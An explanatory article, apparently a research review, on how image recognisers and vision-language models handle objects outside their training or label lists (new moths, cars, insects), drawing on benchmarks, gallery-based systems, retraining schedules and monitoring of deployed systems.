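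High detection scores can still leave experts with a lot of checking. On the island moths, CUBE had an AUROC of 96.1% and an FPR95 of 16.1%. Tan and colleagues don't define FPR95, but under its usual definition, a threshold that rejects 5% of known moths would catch about 165 of the 197 island pictures. If CUBE also processed the benchmark's 18,163 Central American test pictures of known species, it would wrongly reject about 908 of them, so only 15% of the rejected pictures would show an unknown species. That share would be about 6% if FPR95 instead meant the proportion of known moths rejected when the system catches 95% of unknown ones.

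Camera traps would make the checking even harder. In AMI, experts could identify only 38% of the moths in the trap pictures to species. If a model correctly warned that one of the others was unknown, experts would often be unable to confirm it from the picture alone.

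## Do models trained on internet-scale data remove the problem?

Training on pictures from across the internet reduces the problem but does not remove it. Such a model has learned from pictures of many plants and machines that an ordinary recogniser has no label for. But it can still lack the right name when it is used, and its training cannot cover anything that first appeared after it ended.

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text instead of from a fixed set of labels. In CLIP, an influential early example from 2021, one network turns a picture into an embedding and another does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of an excavator". Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a picture, a user supplies a list of names, and the model gives name k the probability

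$$p_k = \frac{e^{\tau \cos(z,\,t_k)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau \cos(z,\,t_j)}}$$

where z is the embedding of the picture, t_k is the embedding of the name, cos measures how similar the two are, and τ is a fixed scale.

If an ordinary recogniser wasn't trained on concrete pumps, its developers have to collect photographs of them and retrain it before it can name one. With a vision-language model, someone only has to add "concrete pump" to the list of names it chooses from. These models also recognise a wide range of things. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) gave six of them the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the models named 62% to 79% of the pictures correctly without retraining.

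### What happens when the right name is not on the list

The formula is softmax again, so the probabilities add up to 100% over the names supplied. Suppose τ is 100 and a picture of a concrete pump has a similarity of 0.26 to "excavator", 0.20 to "wheel loader" and 0.18 to "bulldozer". The model reports 99.7% for "excavator". If the user adds "concrete pump" and its similarity is 0.31, the model reports 99.3% for "concrete pump". Its training may have included thousands of captioned concrete pumps, but it can't give that answer unless the name is on the list.

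Miller and colleagues therefore redefined an unknown class, for vision-language models, as one missing from the list of names. Earlier research had defined it as one missing from the training set.

They tested all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set twice. The first time, the model chose from a list of all 1,000 names. The second time, they removed the correct name for each picture and left the other 999, so every answer was wrong. They then checked whether the model's confidence could separate the correct answers in the first test from the errors in the second.

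Confidence separated correct answers from errors poorly. The best confidence measure tested for each model had an AUROC between 80% and 85%. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct. Those percentages depend on the mix of pictures, and the second test produced more errors than the first produced correct answers. The counts imply that such a threshold accepts roughly 53% to 69% of the pictures whose name is missing, whatever the mix. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct kept at most 11% of the correct answers.

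The test was hard because removing one name usually leaves similar ones. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so a picture of a breed missing from the list has many plausible wrong answers. A foreign oak poses a similar problem when the listed oaks are European.

Miller and colleagues tried to solve the problem by lengthening the list with related names from a large dictionary of nouns. This made the model less accurate and worse at detecting when the right name was missing, because each extra name is another possible wrong answer. They also tried adding meaningless strings such as "braxl". If a picture matched one of these better than any real name, the model rejected it.

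| Model | Accuracy, without → with 2,500 random strings | Pictures with a missing name that still got a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% → 57.3% | 100% → 70% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% → 69.0% | 100% → 52% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% → 68.4% | 100% → 46% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% → 69.1% | 100% → 42% |

The strings caught many errors but also cost accuracy, and with some models they mainly caught errors that already had low confidence.

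These models are now several generations old, and today's assistants can answer in free text without a list, but testers often give them one anyway. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), which covers GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash, includes multiple-choice questions that tell the model to choose a species from a list. Its open questions tell the model to "directly answer with species names", and neither wording mentions the option to decline.

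### Cars launched after the training data ended

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. A user can add the name of a car launched after the cutoff, but the model won't have learned what that car looks like. The name may not help much either, because "EX30" doesn't describe a car the way "concrete pump" describes a machine.

Chang and Chen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 100 test photographs of ten cars, including the Kia EV9 and the Volvo EX30. They say all ten are new models launched after 2023, and infer that CLIP was not trained on them. They do not report checking CLIP's training pictures, and manufacturers often show a car long before they sell it, so those pictures could include some of the ten.

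CLIP chose the right name for 21% of the 100 photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten names. Judging by its precision for the name "EV9", it gave that name to about 70 of the photographs. For six of the ten cars, it got every photograph wrong.

Chang and Chen then tried using written descriptions to connect each car's appearance to its name. They had a language model describe the front of each car from one example photograph and stored the descriptions in a database. For each test photograph, the system wrote a new description, retrieved the most similar stored ones and chose from the names attached to them. This raised accuracy to 37% with five retrieved descriptions and 39% with one.

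The gain was uneven too. With five descriptions, the system recognised all ten photographs of the Rolls-Royce Spectre but also labelled about 24 photographs of other cars as Spectres. Its score on the EV9 fell from seven out of ten to zero. The Mazda EZ6 and the Spectre do not look much alike, but both descriptions included narrow horizontal headlights and a smooth bonnet, and left out details such as the texture of the grille.

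This small experiment appears to be the closest test of how a model handles vehicles newer than its training data. The correct name was always among the ten, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could reject a car whose name was missing. It also used a version of CLIP that is far weaker than current models. A current assistant might do better by reading a badge, or might at least give the correct make. No published test seems to have tried 2026 AI models on vehicles launched after their training cutoffs.

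### Giving the model permission to answer "unknown"

*TerraIncognita* tested whether general-purpose models decline to name insects they had probably not seen in training. Its 237 pictures of "novel" insects were field photographs of rare insects from Ecuador, Brazil and Panama, whereas the moth tests by Chen and colleagues mostly simulated new species by withholding described ones. It also included 200 pictures of known species from iNaturalist. It prompted 12 models to give the order, family, genus and species of each insect, and to answer "Unknown" where they were uncertain.

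"Novel" here means new to the model, whether or not science has already described the species. The organisers consider it almost certain that the training data contained few or no labelled pictures of these species, but they could not inspect the data. They also removed specimens that commercial image classifiers matched to a known species. If a classifier confidently gave a known name to an unfamiliar moth, this step might have removed the kind of look-alike that is hardest to detect.

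The main result, "discovery accuracy" on novel insects, ranged from 55% to 88%. A model scores well on this measure mostly by answering "Unknown" at species level. On known insects, the measure counts any species name as correct, even a wrong one.

| Model | Discovery accuracy, known insects | Discovery accuracy, novel insects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 1.0% | 87.8% |
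| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.0% | 87.8% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |

The top three models have the same score on novel insects, 208 out of 237 pictures. Claude 3 Opus did not give a species name for any known insect, so this is probably the score for answering "Unknown" every time. (Experts had given species names to 12 of the novel species, which may be why that answer did not score 100%.) A high score on novel insects alone is therefore no evidence that a model can tell them from known ones.

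The average of the two columns is a fairer measure. A system that ignored the pictures and gave a species name half the time would average 50%. The best of the 12 models, GPT-4.1, averaged 58%.

The names themselves were mostly wrong below the broadest level. The table gives the best F1 score that any model reached at each level.

| Level | Best F1, known insects | Best F1, novel insects |
|---|---|---|
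| Order (such as beetles) | 100% | 53.0% |
| Family | 44.3% | 16.7% |
| Genus | 13.7% | Not scored |
| Species | 3.0% | Not scored |

*TerraIncognita* states in its summary that the top models score below 2% at species level, but its results table lists 3.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 gave a species name for 61% of the known insects, and its F1 for those names was zero.

At order level, the novel insects are novel subtypes with a correct answer available, since an unfamiliar beetle is still a beetle. Yet the best score fell from 100% to 53%. Resorting to a broader name is therefore less safe than it seems, although differences between the two sets of photographs may explain part of the drop.

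The *TerraIncognita* organisers promised to replace about a quarter of the pictures every three months and track newer models. But the project page gives only the first results, and no later round or scores for 2026 models appear to be available.

*RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026), a test of bird identification, includes somewhat newer models. It asked models "What is the species of this bird?" about 31,885 photographs that show enough to identify the species and 3,253 that do not, for example because two species differ only in their song. GPT-5 correctly named 10.4% of the identifiable birds and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7%. BioCLIP, a much smaller vision-language model for living things, reached 17.0% when choosing from a full list of species. The birds came from genera in which iNaturalist users had struggled to agree on a species, so the models would score higher on a typical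 birdwatcher's photographs.

None of the models separated answerable from unanswerable photographs much better than chance. Rewording the same instruction also changed how often a model declined, from 3% to 23% in one case. An unanswerable photograph may show a common species, so it differs from a photograph of an unknown class. But an app that relies on a prompt such as "say if you are unsure" needs the same ability to decline, and this result suggests that whether it declines could depend as much on the prompt's wording as on the bird.

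Lawrence and colleagues also had to leave out BioCLIP-2, because its training data overlapped with 57% of their answerable photographs. As training collections grow, it becomes harder to be sure that a species is new to a model.

### Comparing a picture with retrieved examples

*DeepTaxon* gives a vision-language model reference pictures, so that it does not have to rely on what it remembers from training. Its index contains 400,000 labelled pictures of 10,000 species. The system handles a new picture in three steps:

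1. It computes the picture's embedding and finds the 16 species in the index with the most similar pictures.
2. It passes the new picture to a vision-language model, together with four example pictures of each of the 16 species.
3. The model writes out a comparison and then either picks one of the 16 names or declares a discovery.

The training answers came automatically from the search results. If the correct species was among the retrieved candidates, the right answer was its name. Otherwise it was "discovery", even if the species was in the index and the search had missed it. The developers first trained the model on 76,621 worked comparisons, then used reinforcement learning on about 10,500 harder cases, rewarding each correct decision.

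On a test with one picture of each of the 10,000 species, *DeepTaxon* named 60.1% correctly. Choosing the species with the most similar picture was correct 34.6% of the time. The correct species was often among the candidates but not ranked first, so the comparison step improved accuracy.

The developers tested discovery with pictures of things that were not in the index. The table compares *DeepTaxon* with a threshold on the highest softmax probability, which they set so that it reduced the classifier's accuracy by at most a twentieth.

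| Pictures of things missing from the index | Softmax threshold | *DeepTaxon* |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Dogs | 33.1% | 42.9% |
| Flowers | 26.2% | 49.4% |
| Food | 74.5% | 95.7% |
| Cars | 77.0% | 99.8% |
| Aircraft | 92.9% | 99.9% |

The index held only living things, so the near-perfect result for cars shows only that the system could tell cars from living things, not that it could tell a new car from older ones. The butterflies are a closer test of that ability. *DeepTaxon* gave a name from the index to 84% of the butterflies whose own names were not in it.

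Retrieval looks much more useful for adding new classes than for noticing them. After its developers replaced its species index with one of labelled car pictures, *DeepTaxon* named 93.0% of the test cars correctly without further training. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a far larger model working without reference pictures, named 3.5%. Most of the benefit came from the index, since picking the car with the most similar picture gave 89.8%. All of these cars had labelled photographs in the index, as cars do in the gallery that Veri-Car searches, so a car launched this week would need labelled photographs added before either system could name it.

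### Looking up the answer

An AI agent is a program that lets a model use tools, such as reverse image search, before it answers. It can search the web for an unfamiliar plant, as a person might. *FIKA-BENCH* (Li and Peng, 2026) tested how much this helps on 311 pictures of products, natural objects, vehicles and cultural artefacts. For each picture, a person had checked a web page that supported the correct answer.

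Kimi-K2.6 had the best score, 25.1%, without tools. The best agent scored 19.0%. Its underlying model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 18.3% on its own, so the tools added less than one percentage point. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 9.0% to 13.8% in one agent program and fell to 8.4% in another.

These scores do not show how often the models fail on everyday objects, because Li and Peng deliberately removed things that strong models could already name. Of 9,110 pictures from six standard collections, only 97 remained after their checks. They also marked an answer wrong if it was too broad, such as the family of an aircraft instead of the exact variant.

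Across the four setups that Li and Peng analysed, 54% of the agents' errors came from finding the wrong object or evidence, or from misjudging what the picture showed. An agent that retrieves a page about a similar-looking plant can end up with a wrong name and a source to support it. Other failures had little to do with recognition. In one setup, 90% of the tool calls failed, mostly because the model tried to use tools that did not exist.

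A more specific tool, for looking up aircraft registration marks, helped more. Many aircraft carry these marks, and anyone can look them up in a public database. An agent's accuracy on 43 aircraft pictures rose from 20.9% to 34.9% when Li and Peng gave it the tool. The lookup would not work on wild plants, which carry no such marks. But it does not depend on the aircraft's shape, so it could work on a type newer than the model's training data if the mark is legible and the database is up to date.

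Li and Peng's benchmark shows that models with web access often fail to find an available answer. It does not measure how well they identify recent releases, because Li and Peng did not require the objects to be newer than the models' training data. One of their examples is a 2007 GMC Yukon.

### Which newcomers are still a problem

How much wider training and lookup can help depends on what people have already published about the object.

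| Object | Wider training | Reference pictures or lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tree with many photographs online | Probably covers it | Can confirm the name |
| New excavator model, under the label "excavator" | Covers many similar machines | Rarely needed |
| Car launched after the training cutoff, by model name | Covers only its resemblance to older cars | Can supply the name once labelled pictures exist |
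| Described moth with hardly any photographs | Covers it poorly | Depends on finding a reference picture |
| Undescribed moth | Covers only its relatives | Cannot supply a name |

For the foreign tree, the remaining risk is that somebody leaves its name off the list, which is much easier to fix than missing training data. The new car is a problem until somebody photographs and labels it. An organisation that maintains its own index could do that in days, while retraining might take months.

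The undescribed moth is as hard to handle as before, because no correct species name exists to add or look up. The system has to recognise that none of the available names fits, and the results for butterflies and insects suggest that models trained on vast collections are still bad at this. Searching doesn't solve this either, because a search returns the closest pictures even when none of them shows the right species.

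## How can new classes be added and errors contained while a system is in use?

Developers can add a new type of car to a recogniser without retraining it if the recogniser identifies cars by comparing pictures. *Veri-Car*, which researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase built for uses such as toll collection and insurance, compares each picture with a gallery of labelled reference pictures. When a car looks unlike everything in the gallery, the system sends the picture to a person to label, then adds the labelled picture to the gallery.

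### One new car's path through *Veri-Car*

Suppose a hatchback went on sale last month and a toll camera photographs one.

1. A detector finds the car and crops the picture around it.
2. A network turns the cropped picture into an embedding of 128 numbers.
3. The system measures the distance to the nearest embedding in the gallery. If the distance is above a threshold, it treats the car as unfamiliar.
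4. A person looks at the unfamiliar picture and labels the car's make, type, model and year, or discards the picture if it doesn't show a car.
5. The picture and its label join the gallery.
6. When the camera photographs another of these hatchbacks, the nearest reference should be the labelled picture, and the system returns its name.

The network's weights don't change, so the hatchback has a label as soon as somebody types one in. The distance check is the weak point, because if the hatchback closely resembles last year's version, the distance will be below the threshold and the system will return last year's name without anybody looking at the picture. A reviewer's mistake can also spread, because the system copies the label of the single nearest reference.

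The developers tested the method on Stanford Cars, where each of the 196 classes is a combination of make, model, type and year. They trained the network on 160 classes and held out 36. With the threshold set to accept 95% of pictures of known classes, the system also accepted 28.7% of pictures of held-out classes (its FPR95), which would never have reached a reviewer.

Once the new classes were in the gallery, the system recognised them fairly well. It correctly named 83.0% of other pictures of those classes with eight reference pictures per new class, and 93.1% with the full reference sets. The gallery held about 41 pictures per class on average.

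A single reference picture is often not enough. The network needed about eight reference pictures of a new class before it accepted more than 80% of later pictures of that class as known. A reviewer who labels the first hatchback should therefore expect to see several more.

These results may be better than a toll operator would get with next year's cars. The developers did not choose the 36 classes by release date, and all of them come from a dataset published in 2013. The network also started from a model trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web pictures gathered years after those cars went on sale, so its training may well have included the "new" cars. Since the dataset's labels include the year, a fairer test could train on the older model years and hold out the newest, starting from a network trained on neither.

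### Retraining and incremental learning

Retraining the whole network on old and new pictures is the most thorough way to add a class, because the network can learn new features that separate the new class from similar ones. It can also be slow. When iNaturalist announced its first new model since March 2020, it said that earlier training runs on 12 million photographs had taken four and a half months.

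Incremental learning trains an existing network further on new classes instead of retraining it from scratch. However, old and new classes share most of the network's weights, so learning the new ones can disrupt recognition of the old ones. Suppose developers add a label for concrete pumps and continue training only on pictures of concrete pumps. Training now rewards the network for answering "concrete pump" and never penalises it for misnaming an excavator. The network may soon call excavators concrete pumps too, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

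Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old pictures into the new training data or by freezing most of the weights. But frozen weights can't learn new features. If a network's embeddings place concrete pumps among excavators, adding a label or new gallery pictures won't separate them.

Adding classes to a gallery can also reduce accuracy on the old ones. In the test of *Veri-Car*, precision on the 160 original classes fell from 96.2% to 95.2% after the 36 new ones were added. The weights hadn't changed, so the extra errors came from cars in the original classes whose nearest reference was now a picture from a new class. The system also became worse at rejecting classes that were still unknown. One percentage point seems a small loss for 36 more classes, but the result doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost with incremental learning, which also changes the weights.

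iNaturalist found a compromise. From August 2022 it released a model every month, and iNaturalist explained that it had adapted each one from the same source model, which had taken about four months to train. Meanwhile, its developers trained the next source model.

iNaturalist also compares each new model with the previous one, using 1,000 observations from each broad group of organisms. This would reveal a general decline in, say, bird identification, but a loss on one bird could disappear in the average. In *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so*, a thread on the platform's forum, one user reports that the software used to identify a poor photograph of a short-toed snake eagle correctly and now suggests the wrong species. Another user put this down to bad luck in the training samples. A single photograph is no evidence of a general decline. But developers could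 check for such losses by keeping a fixed set of pictures for each class and counting how many the old model named correctly and the new one doesn't.

### Giving a broader name

While a new class has no label of its own, a system can give it a broader one. This works best when the broader labels rarely change. *Vehicle Attribute Recognition by Appearance* notes that vehicle types, such as bus and truck, tend to stay the same while makes and models change. When *Veri-Car* got a car's exact class wrong, it still got the make right 77% of the time, but both make and type only 47% of the time.

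Badirli, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *Classifying the unknown*, built a system that names an insect's species if it is known and otherwise names only the genus. It uses a Bayesian model, which compares how probable the insect's measurements are under each possible classification. The model arranges the known species of a genus around a common centre, so an insect can fit the genus without fitting any of those species.

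*Classifying the Unknown* (Badirli, Picard and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports data from 32,848 insects of 1,040 species. The researchers kept 243 species out of training to stand in for undescribed ones. Using each insect's photograph and DNA barcode, the system correctly named 96.7% of insects from known species and gave the right genus for 81.4% of those from the held-out species.

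With photographs alone, the figures fell to 39.1% and 35.9%. A phone app has no DNA data, so the headline results don't apply to it. Nanni, De Gobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Taxonomy with Machine Learning*, explain that the photographs may have done so badly partly because the image network was an older design that the researchers had not adapted to insects. A better network could probably get better results from the same photographs.

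Nanni and colleagues rebuilt the collection, combined several classifiers, and tested their system on 40,050 insects that had a genus name but no species name in the reference database.

| Study | Insects tested | Data | Correct genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badirli and colleagues | Species kept out of training | Photographs | 35.9% |
| Badirli and colleagues | Species kept out of training | DNA | 73.4% |
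| Badirli and colleagues | Species kept out of training | Both | 81.4% |
| Nanni and colleagues | Species kept out of training | Both | 91.4% |
| Nanni and colleagues | Insects with no species name | Both | 48.6% |

The drop from 91.4% to 48.6% suggests that withheld species can be much easier to place than real unnamed ones. The comparison is imperfect because Nanni and colleagues assumed that insects without a species name belonged to undescribed species. Some may belong to described species that nobody had identified.

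In both tests, Nanni and colleagues also specified which insects needed only a genus. In another test on the withheld species, the system did not have this information. It gave a species name only if the highest species score was far enough above the second highest, and otherwise used a network trained on genera. Accuracy could reach about 90% for both species and genera. But an undescribed insect that strongly resembles one known species would have a large gap between its top two scores, so the system would still give it the wrong species name.

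Developers can also train a network to leave the exact class open. Suppose one collection labels cars by model and another labels them only "SUV", and one model appears only in the second. Ordinary training on the merged pictures rewards the network for giving SUVs a high total probability, however it divides that total, so the network tends to mistake the unlabelled model for a known one. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, add an extra answer, "SUV, unknown model", and a gate that sets its share of the total. If the total probability for SUVs is 90% and the gate's value is 0.8, the extra answer gets 72% and the known SUVs share the other 18%.

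In the tests of *Arbor*, at least one class in almost every broad group had only the group's label in training. *Arbor* returned the right broad label for 85% of pictures of such classes among cars, 76% among birds and 83% among aircraft. Seven other classifiers that use both broad and exact labels did so for at most 17%. But *Arbor* also gives known classes a broad label more often.

These classes had pictures in training, though, so the results do not apply to a car released afterwards. The method could help after people have photographed a new class but before anyone has labelled it exactly. iNaturalist began doing something similar in 2019. According to its *Vision Model Updates*, it pooled the photographs of species that had too few and used them to train a label for the genus or a higher group.

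A broad answer still needs a rejection threshold, because a new object may not fit any of the broader labels either.

### Is regular retraining enough?

Developers who retrain often may still need a gallery or broader labels, because retraining can only add a class after people have recognised, photographed and labelled it, and the new model then has to reach the user's device. iNaturalist's records show how long each stage can take.

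| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising and naming the class | An orchid photographed in Colombia in 2019, reported as a newly described species in December 2025 | About 6 years |
| Collecting pictures | About 100 photographs and 60 observations per species | Depends on the species |
| Waiting for the next update | A new model every month or two | Up to 2 months |
| Training and release | Version 2.27, with data up to 16 November 2025, released on 7 January 2026 | 52 days |
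| Reaching a phone app | Version 2.13, with data up to 31 March 2024, added to the Seek app in February 2025 | At least 10 months after the data ended |

The release dates for version 2.27 come from loarie's (2026) announcement on iNaturalist's blog, *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.13) with 1,656 new taxa* gives the cutoff for version 2.13, and the information that this version had reached Seek, an identification app from the same organisation, comes from a report on the iNaturalist Forum.

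The orchid grows in a single patch of high mountain grassland and flowers once a year. At least seven other users had also photographed it, according to an article on the same blog. If each had contributed one observation, the total would still be far below 60. Retraining every month instead of every two would shorten the average wait for the next update by about two weeks, which matters little when collecting enough pictures could take years.

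Regular retraining is better suited to a popular new car, because hundreds of photographs could exist within weeks of its launch and the maker has already named it. Most of the delay would then come from training and distributing the updated model, which a company can control.

Phone apps can keep using an old model long after the main one has been updated. Seek moved from version 2.17 to version 2.20 in January 2026, according to the iNaturalist Forum, when the website already had version 2.27. The live suggestions in iNaturalist's newer app also used version 2.20 until July 2026, when they moved to a simplified version 2.30, the forum reported. If the data cutoffs between versions 2.13 and 2.27 were evenly spaced, the data for version 2.20 ended in about January 2025. The live suggestions in June 2026 would then have relied on data almost a year and a half old, even though the website had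 received over 1,300 new groups of organisms on 20 May.

iNaturalist is also trying to shorten the wait for a name. In December 2025 it began a pilot that gives provisional names, such as *Calonarius* sp. 'CA02', to mushrooms that biologists have not formally described. Each name needs a supporting DNA barcode, and iNaturalist does not send observations under these names to GBIF. People can therefore start collecting pictures under a common name without adding unconfirmed species to the database that ecologists use.

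### How much work reviewers have

There seem to be no published measurements of how long reviewers in these services spend on unfamiliar pictures, or how long the pictures wait for review. *Veri-Car* doesn't report how long labelling took either.

iNaturalist clearly wants more reviewers. From 15 December 2025 to 15 January 2026 it ran a recruitment drive whose first task was to sort observations without any name into broad groups such as plants or insects. The volumes are large. In July 2026, nearly 50,000 accounts added nearly 350,000 observations for an event called Moth Week. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, looking at all of them once would take about 2,900 hours.

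Suppose a toll operator's cameras photograph 2,000 cars a day, of which 20 are new models. At the error rates reported in *Veri-Car*, the system would send reviewers pictures of roughly 14 new cars and 99 familiar ones, and would mistake the other six new cars for older models. Labelling the new cars gradually reduces the 14 but not the 99, because the threshold rejects 5% of familiar cars whatever the gallery contains. Grouping similar pictures would save some effort, since one label could then cover several pictures of the same model.

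### Monitoring and testing in use

A rise in the share of pictures that a system rejects can reveal that new classes have arrived. The toll operator's system would reject about 100 cars a day if there were no new models, and 127 if new models made up 2% of the traffic. Chance usually moves the daily count by only about 10, so an increase of 27 should be noticeable. If new models made up only 0.5% of the traffic, the seven extra rejections a day would be too few to distinguish from chance. Over 30 days, however, they would add up to about 200, while chance would typically move the total by about 50.

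A dirty lens also raises the rejection rate, so operators should track it separately for each camera or region. The rate barely changes if a new car looks so much like an old one that the system accepts it. To find such cars, reviewers also have to check pictures that the system accepted. In the example with 20 new cars, only about 0.3% of the accepted pictures show a new model. The chance that a random sample of n pictures includes at least one is

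$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^n$$

which reaches 95% only at about 1,000 pictures. Random checks are therefore a slow way to find rare newcomers. It would be quicker to take a manufacturer's list of recent launches, photograph those cars and see what the system calls them.

Developers can also test the current model on each new batch of pictures, such as the latest three months' worth, before adding it to the training data. They can measure accuracy separately for each region and for vehicles released before and after the model's training data ended. If accuracy falls only on the newer vehicles, the developers probably need pictures of those vehicles. If it falls on older vehicles in one country, more pictures of new releases won't help much. The test has to include vehicles that none of the model's labels fit.

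Users need to know what a system covers and up to what date. When iNaturalist releases a model, it gives the date of the training data and lists the groups it has added. iNaturalist explains that anyone can check a species' page to see whether the model includes it. A car recogniser could state that it covers car models on sale in the European Union up to 31 March 2026. A phone app should give the date for the model on the phone, which may be much older than the one on the website.

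### What to do when the system gives no name

Rejecting a picture instead of naming what it shows prevents an error only if the next step is safe without the name. A plant app can tell a forager not to eat the plant, but a moving machine has to act within seconds, which is too soon for a reviewer to answer.

The safest design doesn't need to identify the obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile factory robot that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to any obstacle, and a safety monitor, a simple component that checks the robot's behaviour, compares that distance with the robot's braking distance. Because this check applies to anything the laser detects, the robot can stop for a new machine as reliably as for an old one.

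On a road, this rule would be too cautious. In another example from Ferreira and colleagues, a car's emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. The system needs the object's class to choose between these actions. Stopping for everything would make the car nearly unusable.

The car could treat any object it can't identify as a pedestrian. But if its threshold rejected 5% of familiar vehicles, it would brake hard for those too, which could cause collisions. It could instead slow down at the first rejection and stop only if it still couldn't identify the object when the object was nearly within braking distance. A few more camera frames might be enough to identify a familiar lorry that was partly hidden. They wouldn't identify an object outside the label set, so the car must start slowing while it still has room to stop.
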